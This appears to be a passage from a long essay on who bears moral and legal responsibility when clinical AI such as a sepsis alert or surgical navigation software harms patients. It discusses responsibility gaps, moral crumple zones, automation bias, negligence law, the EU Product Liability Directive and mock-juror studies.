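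Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds a similar gap by ruling out the programmers, the commander and the machine in turn. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not to blame if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it has since learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander is not to blame because he sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to be held responsible. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in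 it.

He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because the speed of combat will push people out of the decision. He adds, more relevantly to medicine, that a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision, if she relies on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because a computer has classified it as hostile. The ward doctor deciding whom to visit is in a similar position, since the alerts and their absence shape her idea of who is ill.

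But the sepsis alert is very different from Sparrow's aircraft. It has no aims, and it compares a score with a threshold that a person chose. Sparrow accepts that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because he took that risk. By the same reasoning, a hospital that installs an imperfect alert accepts the risk that it will miss some patients. Sparrow's argument therefore supports a responsibility gap more strongly for future weapons than for an alert that a hospital buys.

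### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The opposite worry is that people do assign blame, but to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. When the nose was high enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. French investigators named a combination of causes,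 including this feedback and the pilots' training, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish objects that the operators in her cases were given more of the blame than they had of the control. She does not claim they were faultless. The Air France pilots, for example, should have been able to recover from the stall.

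A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same accident, because the gap concerns who deserves blame and the crumple zone concerns who gets it. Both would be present if nobody deserved blame for the sepsis death but the hospital disciplined the doctor. The lack of a guilty party might make her punishment more likely, because a grieving family wants someone to answer for the death and her name is in the record. A crumple zone can also form without a gap. If managers knew about the beta-blocker problem and told nobody, they deserve blame even if the doctor receives it. The Air France crash looks more like this case, given what Airbus knew about the sensors.

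Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a particular wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician delivered another dose. People sued the manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed a computer in its headline. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.

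The sepsis doctor is more exposed to blame than those technicians. The nurse's timestamped note is in the record, and anyone who knows how the night ended will see it as an obvious warning, though it may not have looked like one at 2 a.m. among the notes of 60 patients. Elish chose a handful of famous accidents, so her work shows how an operator can become a crumple zone but not how often this happens in hospitals.

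### Control over the whole system

Diplomats and campaigners who wanted to limit autonomous weapons introduced the principle of "meaningful human control", but they did not define it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define it. They argue that a person can be part of a process and still lack control over it if she cannot influence the parts that matter, has too little information or does not understand what the machine can do.

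Like Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly her own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may lack this control, because she may see every reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, yet be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to the whole process by which people and machines act together, and derive two conditions from it.

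The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system can give correct answers and still fail this condition. For example, one program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on photographs of wolves in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

A sepsis alert could fail in the same way. Suppose it learned that patients whose doctors have ordered blood cultures often turn out to have sepsis. It would perform well on old records, but it would mostly alert doctors to patients they already suspected. The software in the invented case fails differently. The relevant reason is to treat a dangerous infection early, but the software gives weight to a fast heart rate even in a patient whose medicine prevents one. Missing a single patient does not violate the condition, because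 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough reliability for the purpose, though someone still has to decide how much that is.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these may be the reasons of designers, managers or lawmakers rather than the doctor's. A hospital might set a high threshold for alerts because constant false alerts exhaust its staff, while the doctor would accept more false alerts to miss fewer patients. Whose reasons should prevail is a moral question that the tracking condition does not settle.

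The tracing condition requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him or her accountable for its effects. The sepsis alert could easily fail this condition, because each person knows only part of what is necessary.

| Person | Knowledge of the software | Knowledge of the ward | View of his or her own role |
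|---|---|---|---|
| The company's engineer | Detailed | Slight | Supplies a tool that the hospital will test and supervise |
| The manager who bought it | Mostly from the company's documents | Partial | Provides an extra aid that doctors will check |
| The ward doctor | Slight | Detailed | Looks after the sickest patients while the alert covers the rest |

The manager thinks the doctor is checking for the alert's mistakes, while the doctor thinks the alert is monitoring the patients she has no time to see. Both beliefs are understandable, but together they leave the man on the beta-blocker unmonitored. This happened because the purchase was badly organised, and it would have happened even if the software were simple enough for anyone to understand.

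The hospital could satisfy the tracing condition by appointing a physician to test the alert on its own patients, review the cases it misses, adjust the threshold and answer for the results. The night doctor would have no more control than before. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if its supervisor is nearly powerless, and showing that someone has that control does not show that the supervisor deserves blame.

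### Control before the night began

The most direct reply to the gap is that designers and buyers had, at an earlier stage, the control that the doctor lacked. The company could have tested its software on patients who take beta-blockers. The hospital chose the product, the threshold and the number of doctors on duty. If either knew about the weakness, or would have found it with reasonable care, it deserves blame for the death. Matthias's argument that programmers lose control as machines learn does not excuse a company that skipped an obvious test before the sale.

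The reply becomes harder to apply as the number of contributors grows. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, describe software that looks for malformations in brain scans. The people behind it include:

- the makers of the scanner and of the software that cleans up its images;
- the technicians who maintain a reference atlas of the brain, and the hospitals that supplied its data;
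- the researchers who decided which measurements to use;
- the programmers who built the classifier.

The clinician sees only the combined result of other people's work, which could be unsafe even if each person's part was acceptable. The company that makes a sepsis alert, for example, might assume that hospitals test the software locally, while the hospital assumes that the company has already tested it on every common type of patient.

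Even then, somebody usually had the job of making sure that the parts worked together, and a hospital that asked nobody to test the alert is itself at fault. This reply fails only if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the company tested the software widely and disclosed its weaknesses, and the hospital monitored it and warned its doctors, but the software still missed a patient with a very rare combination of conditions, who died. Nobody would deserve blame, but the death would be much like one from a rare reaction to a properly prescribed drug. Doctors and patients are already familiar with such misfortunes, and few people would call them a new kind of moral problem.

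### Accepting the job and failing to check

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Could a doctor be responsible in a similar way, because she agreed to supervise a machine she could not control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this kind of responsibility with a pilot who relies on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Before he flies, he has a duty to check, or have others check, that his equipment will let him do his job. If he neglects this and later cannot prevent a crash, he may be responsible. But he also has to trust engineers and inspectors, and responsibility can pass back to them if they did their work badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make it possible for operators to check their equipment.

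This reasoning supports only modest duties for the ward doctor. She should learn what the alert measures, ask about its known weaknesses and report the failures she sees. She cannot test it on thousands of old records before her first shift. The hospital installed the alert before she arrived, and if she refused to work with it, 60 patients might have no doctor. A military medic under orders may have even less choice. The drunk driver knew of the danger and could easily have avoided it, which is not true of the ward doctor. The comparison fits much better for a senior physician who recommended buying the software without asking how many patients it misses.

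A doctor might still be at fault for what she failed to check. Verdicchio and Perin propose a rule from the law on teamwork, which they call the principle of confidence. Under this rule, a surgeon may assume that the other members of the team are doing their jobs until something indicates otherwise. A doctor may likewise rely on diagnostic software until she sees concrete signs of an error or uses it outside its approved purpose. She then has a duty to contradict it.

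Helpfully, the rule does not require the doctor to repeat all of the machine's work. It is also fairly clear that once the nurse telephones about the patient's confusion, the doctor cannot excuse herself by pointing out that no alert appeared. An unread note is a harder case because, as Verdicchio and Perin admit, a doctor may notice signs of an error only if she is already checking. An alert that never came is harder still, since the doctor has no recommendation to examine. Verdicchio and Perin also acknowledge that their rule assumes the software is normally reliable, which nobody has yet shown for some medical AI. A hospital that has never tested its alert therefore has no good basis for telling doctors that they may rely on it.

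### Taking responsibility without fault

People sometimes accept responsibility for harm that was not their fault. Champagne and Tonkens suggest using this willingness to close Sparrow's gap in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does.

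A hospital's medical director could make such a promise about the sepsis alert. After the death, she would meet the family, explain what went wrong, arrange compensation and have the software changed. The family would at least know whom to ask. Her promise might also change what happens before anyone dies, because having to answer for the alert would give her a strong reason to test it.

But the promise cannot make her blameworthy. If she took every reasonable precaution, she deserves no more blame after the death than she did before it. She has accepted accountability, and perhaps liability and the duty to prevent a recurrence. It also matters who makes the promise, because only someone who controls the system can use it to make patients safer. If the hospital asked the night doctor to sign a statement that she was responsible for every patient the alert missed, it would be creating a moral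 crumple zone in writing. She could not change the software and, as a junior doctor, would be in a poor position to refuse.

### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is worth worrying about. Daniel Tigard argues that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to adapt to new technology, since it includes asking for reasons and demanding change as well as blaming. Peter Königs asks those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it arises and why it would be bad.

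Königs's challenge is stronger in medicine than in war. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, out of respect for the people killed. Medicine has no rule that somebody must deserve blame for every death. Matthias himself describes an operator on Earth who loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost.

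Blame has uses that an insurance payment cannot replace. Fear of it can make companies careful, and a family may feel that compensation without blame treats the death as a business expense. Still, the hospital can keep much of the incentive by requiring the company or itself to pay whenever the alert fails, regardless of fault. It can also give the family a full explanation and an apology. If it does both and fixes the software, little practical harm seems to come from nobody deserving blame.

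The sepsis case becomes troubling if the other kinds of responsibility are missing too. The company could refer the family to the hospital, the hospital could refer them to the doctor, and the doctor could truthfully say that she has no power over the software. If no one has the duty to prevent a recurrence, the next patient on a beta-blocker would be in the same danger. For hospitals, this seems a more urgent problem than a lack of people to blame.

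### When deference is a fault

So far, the doctor's fault has depended on what she could have known, but it may also depend on how she treated the evidence available to her. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx divide the bias into two types. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, she considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They apply both terms whether the machine makes a wrong recommendation or fails to give an alert.

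Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with reasonable time and effort. On this account, an error that results from an unreasonable workload is not automation bias. The same death could therefore be classified differently depending on whether the workload was reasonable.

| What the doctor did that night | Category | Where to look for fault |
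|---|---|---|
| Had time to read the note, but did not because no alert had appeared | Weak automation bias | Her negligence |
| Read the note, suspected sepsis, then dropped the idea because no alert had appeared | Strong automation bias | Her deference to the software |
| Was treating another patient's cardiac arrest and had no chance to read it | Neither | The hospital's staffing |

A fourth version is harder to classify. Suppose she opened the note but was tired and did not take in the word "confused". Her error does not fit the weak type, because she consulted the evidence, but it does not fit the strong type well either, because she never weighed that evidence against the missing alert. Something similar happened in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, where many students opened the reference that identified the dangerous drug and still missed it.

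Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias involves a distinct moral failure. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but he sends the patient home because the software has classified it as benign and he considers the software a better authority. In their view, he gives up part of his own agency and fails in his duty to the patient. He fails in that duty even if the software is usually right, because hospitals keep a human in such decisions to weigh the reasons in the particular case.

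One objection is that a good track record is evidence about the particular case. If the software is right far more often than the radiologist when they disagree, deferring to it will save more patients. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on something that people cannot check. But they reply that a person can be biased even if she has little confidence in her own judgement. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, but defers to an AI that rates him a high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, and so has a specific reason to distrust the AI here, whatever its general record.

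This example suggests judging the doctor by what she knew about the software, rather than by whether it turned out to be wrong. If the sepsis doctor knew that the software relies on heart rate, and saw that the patient took a beta-blocker, she had a specific reason to ignore the missing alert. If she knew only that the alert usually catches sepsis, it was reasonable to give its absence some weight, even though doing so led to a mistake.

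Strong automation bias is difficult to measure without such a test. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the pathology experiment, in which experts made 560 estimates and in 67 of them adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Switching improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, so the experts abandoned right judgements in 7% of cases. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as strong bias, but an expert who changed her mind could not know whether her estimate would get better or worse.

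Better evidence comes from a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Similar advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. People sometimes defer to a machine against their own assessment, though players in a game have no patient to protect and no professional duty to use their judgement.

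### Does a predictable failing excuse the doctor?

A failing is more excusable when a person could not have avoided it with reasonable effort. It does not become excusable just because many people share it. Many drivers look at their phones, for example, but each of them can stop. A doctor who never reads nursing notes because she expects the software to do her work has made a choice, so she has less excuse than a doctor who skims the fortieth note of the night and misses a word, a lapse that conscientious people also suffer.

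One way to judge her is to imagine ten competent doctors in her place, with the same patients, software and amount of sleep. If eight of them would have missed the note despite working conscientiously, her mistake reveals little about her. She was unlucky that the patient was on her ward, and colleagues who make the same mistake on a quiet night escape blame only because nobody dies. If eight would have read the note, she has much less of an excuse. Experiments on automation bias could help to estimate how many doctors would make such a mistake with a real device, but only if the experimental conditions resemble those on the ward.

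Her employer's position is different because it can plan for a rate of failure without knowing who will fail. Suppose the alert misses 20 in every 100 patients with sepsis. In Chen and colleagues' mammography experiment, readers' detection of cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% to 39%. If ward doctors reacted the same way, they would find about 8 of those 20 patients instead of 14. The hospital could expect about six more missed patients, though it could not know in advance which ones. The alert might still be worth having if it led to earlier treatment for many of the other 80.

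A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch the alert's misses should therefore find out how often they do. Researchers have published evidence of automation bias since the 1990s, so a hospital can hardly claim to be surprised by the general tendency. If it ran no test and had affordable ways to reduce the danger, it deserves blame for relying on a weak safeguard. It could have lowered the alert's threshold or asked nurses to telephone about new confusion. The company could have added what Jovchevski and colleagues call a defeater, a signal that the system's output may be unreliable, such as a notice that a beta-blocker makes this patient's heart rate misleading. They warn that too many such signals would overload doctors, who might then dismiss them as a formality.

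Jovchevski and colleagues trace strong automation bias partly to institutions. An employer that demands a long justification every time staff disagree with the machine teaches them that accepting its answer is safer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the bias as the operator's moral failure. A doctor who defers to the machine after years of encouragement from the hospital is less blameworthy than one who defers against the hospital's advice.

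Excusing the doctor does not automatically make the hospital guilty, because blame is not a fixed amount that must be assigned to someone. The hospital deserves blame only if its own conduct fell short. The doctor deserves blame if she read the note, recognised the signs of sepsis and had time to act, but did nothing. If the hospital also knew that its alert missed such patients and had told nobody, it deserves blame as well, and neither's fault reduces the other's.

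Asking doctors to explain their decisions, even when they have a good excuse, may also prevent errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues in which people made fewer omission and commission errors if they knew beforehand that they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Being accountable for a different part of the task did not help. A hospital could therefore review a sample of each doctor's decisions, including ones that turned out well, and ask for the reasons. If a doctor learns only after a patient's death that she must explain her decisions, that knowledge can't affect the patient's care.

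## Who is blamed when a supervised system harms a patient?

When a supervised machine harms a patient, the simplest legal claim is usually against the clinician who made the final decision, even if the software made the first mistake. The clinician's employer or insurer often pays the compensation. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so most of the evidence on who is blamed comes from legal analysis and experiments with mock jurors.

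### The four parts of a negligence claim

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, give an example from diabetes care in the UK. Software reads a patient's electronic records and recommends starting insulin. The clinician talks to the patient, then accepts the recommendation or makes her own decision. Suppose she accepts it, and the patient's blood sugar later falls so low that he has a seizure. To win a negligence claim against her, he has to prove four things:

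1. Duty: she owed him proper care. She was treating him, so nobody is likely to dispute this.
2. Breach: she acted less carefully than a reasonably competent clinician would have.
3. Causation: he would have avoided the seizure if she had acted properly.
4. Harm: the seizure injured him.

He does not have to prove that the software was faulty or explain how it reached its recommendation. Another diabetes specialist can read the notes and say whether starting insulin was reasonable.

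Claims in the United States and Germany have much the same structure, but they differ in who decides whether there was a breach of duty. In the US, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint independent experts whose opinions are often decisive (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In England, a judge decides. The EU has no single law of medical negligence, so each member state applies its own.

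### Why the clinician is the easiest defendant

The patient with diabetes could also sue the hospital or the software company. Under the law of England and Wales, each claim requires different evidence.

| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | Her carelessness injured him | Showing that a competent clinician would have acted differently |
| The hospital, as her employer | She was negligent in doing her job | He must first establish her fault |
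| The hospital, for its own conduct | For example, poor training in the software injured him | He needs evidence about how the hospital was run |
| The software company | A defect in its product injured him | He has to find the defect, and the software may not legally be a product |

The last claim is hard partly because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Act. Courts assess a defect as of the time of supply, so a fault introduced by a later update falls outside the Act. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The patient could sue the company for negligence instead, but would still need expensive experts to find out what went wrong in the software.

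Under a 1978 Act, a clinician who loses such a case can ask the company to contribute to the damages. She then has to show that the company is liable to the patient, which is as hard for her as it was for the patient. The company's contract may also exclude such claims.

Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing liability as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. In their example, the clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own judgement. Under NHS England's guidance, a healthcare professional must nevertheless make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The clinician could therefore be held responsible for a flaw in the software that she did not know about and could not correct.

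Negligence law gives a specialist who follows faulty software some protection against becoming a liability sink, the person who bears the legal blame for the system's error. If a competent clinician would have had no reason to suspect the software, following it was not a breach, and the claim against her should fail. She becomes a liability sink only if the court expects her to have caught the error, for example because another specialist testifies that the notes made the danger obvious, which may be easy to say in hindsight. If the court accepts that she acted reasonably, the loss may fall on the patient instead, because his remaining claims are difficult.

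The liability-sink argument is also weaker if it is about money. English hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, so hospital doctors seldom pay compensation themselves, and US physicians usually have malpractice insurance. But the English hospital's liability depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. In the US, an insurer that pays a claim on behalf of a named physician must report the payment to a national database, which hospitals check before letting the physician practise. Clinicians involved in a serious error may also suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, whoever pays. Clinicians therefore mainly bear the blame and its personal consequences, which insurance does little to reduce.

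Lawton and colleagues' main remedy is for the software to predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin. The clinician and patient could then discuss the options. The clinician would still be liable for the decision, but it would be more fully her own. This would help less if the predictions were wrong, since she could check neither a predicted risk of a heart attack nor a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham for insurance that would pool the risk between clinicians and software companies.

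How courts would treat the clinician is still largely a matter of prediction. A 2020 article on radiology in the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. In 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason to study simulated ones. No series of judgments yet shows whether courts blame clinicians for errors they could not have caught.

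### The lawsuit over Erin Ralph's sinus surgery

One continuing American dispute shows how hard a claim against a manufacturer can be. The patient, Erin Ralph, did not sue her surgeon, which would have been easier. In June 2022, she had an operation in Fort Worth, Texas, to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. Her surgeon used the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had announced in 2021 that TruDi now included AI. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

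Ralph had a stroke after the operation. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon about the position of his instruments, and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, caused a blood clot. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and the case was ongoing at publication.

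Before suing, Ralph asked a court to make Acclarent hand over documents and answer questions under oath. She said she needed the information to decide whether to bring a product liability claim, because such claims are expensive and slow. The trial court agreed, but in June 2024 the Texas Court of Appeals directed it to deny her request and ordered Ralph to pay the costs of the appellate proceeding (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024).

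Yeary (2024), on a law blog sympathetic to manufacturers, explains that Ralph's petition repeated the wording of the procedural rule without giving supporting facts. Ralph had also acknowledged that she already had evidence of an alleged defect in the AI. She had questioned her surgeon and the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, but their evidence about the cause of her injury was inconclusive. The court ruled only on what she could obtain before suing and did not decide whether the AI was at fault. The case illustrates Lawton and colleagues' point about expense, although they were writing about English law.

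Ralph's choice of defendant fits their argument less well. She sued Acclarent and others, but a January 2025 court filing, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), describes her surgeon as a "nonparty". Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. If so, the records would support a claim that the machine misled him, and might make it harder to argue that he was careless.

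Unlike most supervisors, the surgeon also consulted for Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 in fees from 2014 to 2024, according to a federal database cited by Reuters. Another patient, Donna Fernihough, had a stroke after he operated on her with TruDi in 2023, and she has also sued Acclarent. Her suit alleges that he warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI. Acclarent denies her allegations too, and Reuters could not confirm the warning. If he did warn the company, he could raise problems with the people who controlled the system but could not make them act.

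Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration do not show what the AI did. In the three years or so before Acclarent added AI to TruDi, the agency received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving the device. In the next four years, it received at least 100, about nine times as many per year. But surgeons may have used the device more often, and people may have become more willing to report problems. The agency also warns that reports can be incomplete or duplicated and cannot by themselves establish blame. A fair comparison would require the number of operations with each version and a check of what went wrong in each case.

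### How the EU's new directive treats software

The EU is about to make claims like Ralph's easier in its member states. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive that the UK's Consumer Protection Act draws on.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the defect comes from an update or the software's continued learning and was within the manufacturer's control. A hospital that substantially modified a system without the manufacturer's involvement could itself become liable as a manufacturer.

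The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a patient has brought a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

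The patient still has to show, sometimes with the help of a presumption, that the product was defective, and a wrong answer from a machine doesn't necessarily make it defective. If the company that makes the diabetes software tested it properly and disclosed that it gives poor advice to one patient in 50, a court might find that the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The directive also leaves claims against clinicians to national law. A patient in Germany could therefore still sue the doctor, and might find it easier than before to sue the company.

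The UK has left the EU and does not have to adopt the directive. Lawton and colleagues, who wrote while the directive was still a proposal, suggest that the UK may need similar reforms to keep clinicians from becoming liability sinks.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees with the machine

In the US, a clinician's liability may depend on whether jurors think it was careless to disagree with a machine that turned out to be right. A team from Brown University, Seton Hall University and Penn State tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how the team presented mock jurors with a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged.

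The 282 participants were more likely to find a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Nearly 75% found a breach in that case, compared with 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's output. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

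The radiologist missed the same abnormality in both versions. Jurors may have taken the first reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. But an extra reading takes time, and reading first is not a proven way to catch a machine's errors. It did not help the participants in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital could therefore adopt a procedure that protects its radiologists in court without making patients safer.

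AJMC (2026), a trade publication, notes that the result may not carry over to real trials, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. A jury could see such omission errors quite differently, because the record would contain no ignored warning.

Even 53% is high enough to give radiologists a reason to agree with the machine. Suppose a radiologist believes 100 flags are false, and she is right about 98 of them. If she overrides all 100, she spares 98 patients a needless follow-up scan, but two patients go untreated, and their records show that the AI was right. If she accepts all 100, nobody goes untreated, and the 98 patients who have a needless scan have little reason to sue. Accepting every flag is therefore safest for her, although nearly all the patients would be better off without the scan.

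Telling jurors how often the machine is wrong might weaken this incentive. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC that in some of the team's other experiments people were more sympathetic when they knew the AI's error rate. A juror who hears only that the radiologist ignored a correct warning may think she was reckless, but might judge her differently after hearing that 98 of 100 such warnings were false.

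Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether people outside the US also judge doctors more harshly for rejecting a machine's advice. In their scenario, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's usual AI system, and the treatment harms her. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the results by the dose the doctor gave.

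| Dose the patient received | AI's recommendation | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Different dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper gives the third rating by German physicians as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

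In the US sample, the rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the doctor, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Participants thus cared somewhat more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether she had followed standard practice. German physicians responded most to the AI when the dose was non-standard, and the German public responded most when it was standard.

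Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. Their results also suggest that the law may encourage doctors to defer to the software. If two doctors gave the same patient the same dose, with the same result, people would think less of the one whose software had recommended a different one. This can be fair, since a good system's recommendation is evidence about the right dose, but the study's participants did not learn how accurate this system was.

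The effects were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly found the doctors' decisions reasonable. The experiment used one invented case, and the researchers told participants that the decision had caused the harm, whereas a real patient would have to prove it. They also excluded many people who failed attention checks or did not finish, including nearly half of the US participants. The 248 German physicians came from academic hospitals and may not judge as court-appointed experts would.

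### When the public blames the hospital

The public may hold a hospital more responsible for an error that involves AI than for one by a physician alone. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked people how responsible a hospital was for an injury and whether they would complain or take legal action. In the first experiment, with 299 people, the hospital's average responsibility rating was 5.80 when only AI was involved, 5.10 when a physician and AI worked together and 4.67 when only a physician was involved.

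The second experiment, with 602 people, distinguished three ways a physician and AI can work together. In each column, a higher number means a stronger reaction against the hospital.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI did the main task with limited oversight | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
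| AI went first and the physician reviewed its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Physician combined AI input with an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only the fourth arrangement clearly reduced the hospital's rated responsibility compared with AI alone, bringing it almost to the level for a physician alone. It also reduced the likelihood of a complaint, but the drop in likely legal action could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Having a physician review the AI's output, which is how most decision support works, made no clear difference. People seem to distinguish between a physician who makes a judgement and one who merely approves the machine's judgement.

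Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. Doing so could expose physicians to more blame. The published comparisons cover only the hospital's responsibility, so they cannot show whether the blame disappeared or moved to the physician. If it moved, a hospital could protect its reputation by advertising that a physician makes every decision, even if she has only two minutes for each one, which would place her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same participants to rate the physician, the hospital and the software company separately.

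### What clinicians expect, and what hospitals could do

Clinicians mostly expect to take the blame. *Should Physicians Take the Rap?* (Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 14 cardiologists and six nurse coordinators about AI that would support decisions about advanced heart failure but whose reasoning users cannot inspect. The clinicians disagreed about whether such software creates a responsibility gap, and some thought the question irrelevant to medical decisions. But all 20 said that if anyone was responsible for the AI's use and outcomes, it was physicians.

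Lang and colleagues could not always tell from these answers whether the clinicians thought physicians should be responsible or merely expected that they would be. A cardiologist who says "it will be me" may be accepting a duty or predicting a lawsuit. The researchers doubt that placing responsibility on physicians in this way is morally adequate.

In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report similar views among British clinicians who tried simulated AI tools in mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth. The clinicians and the actors who played their patients all expected the clinician to be liable, whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians who expect this may stop using the software.

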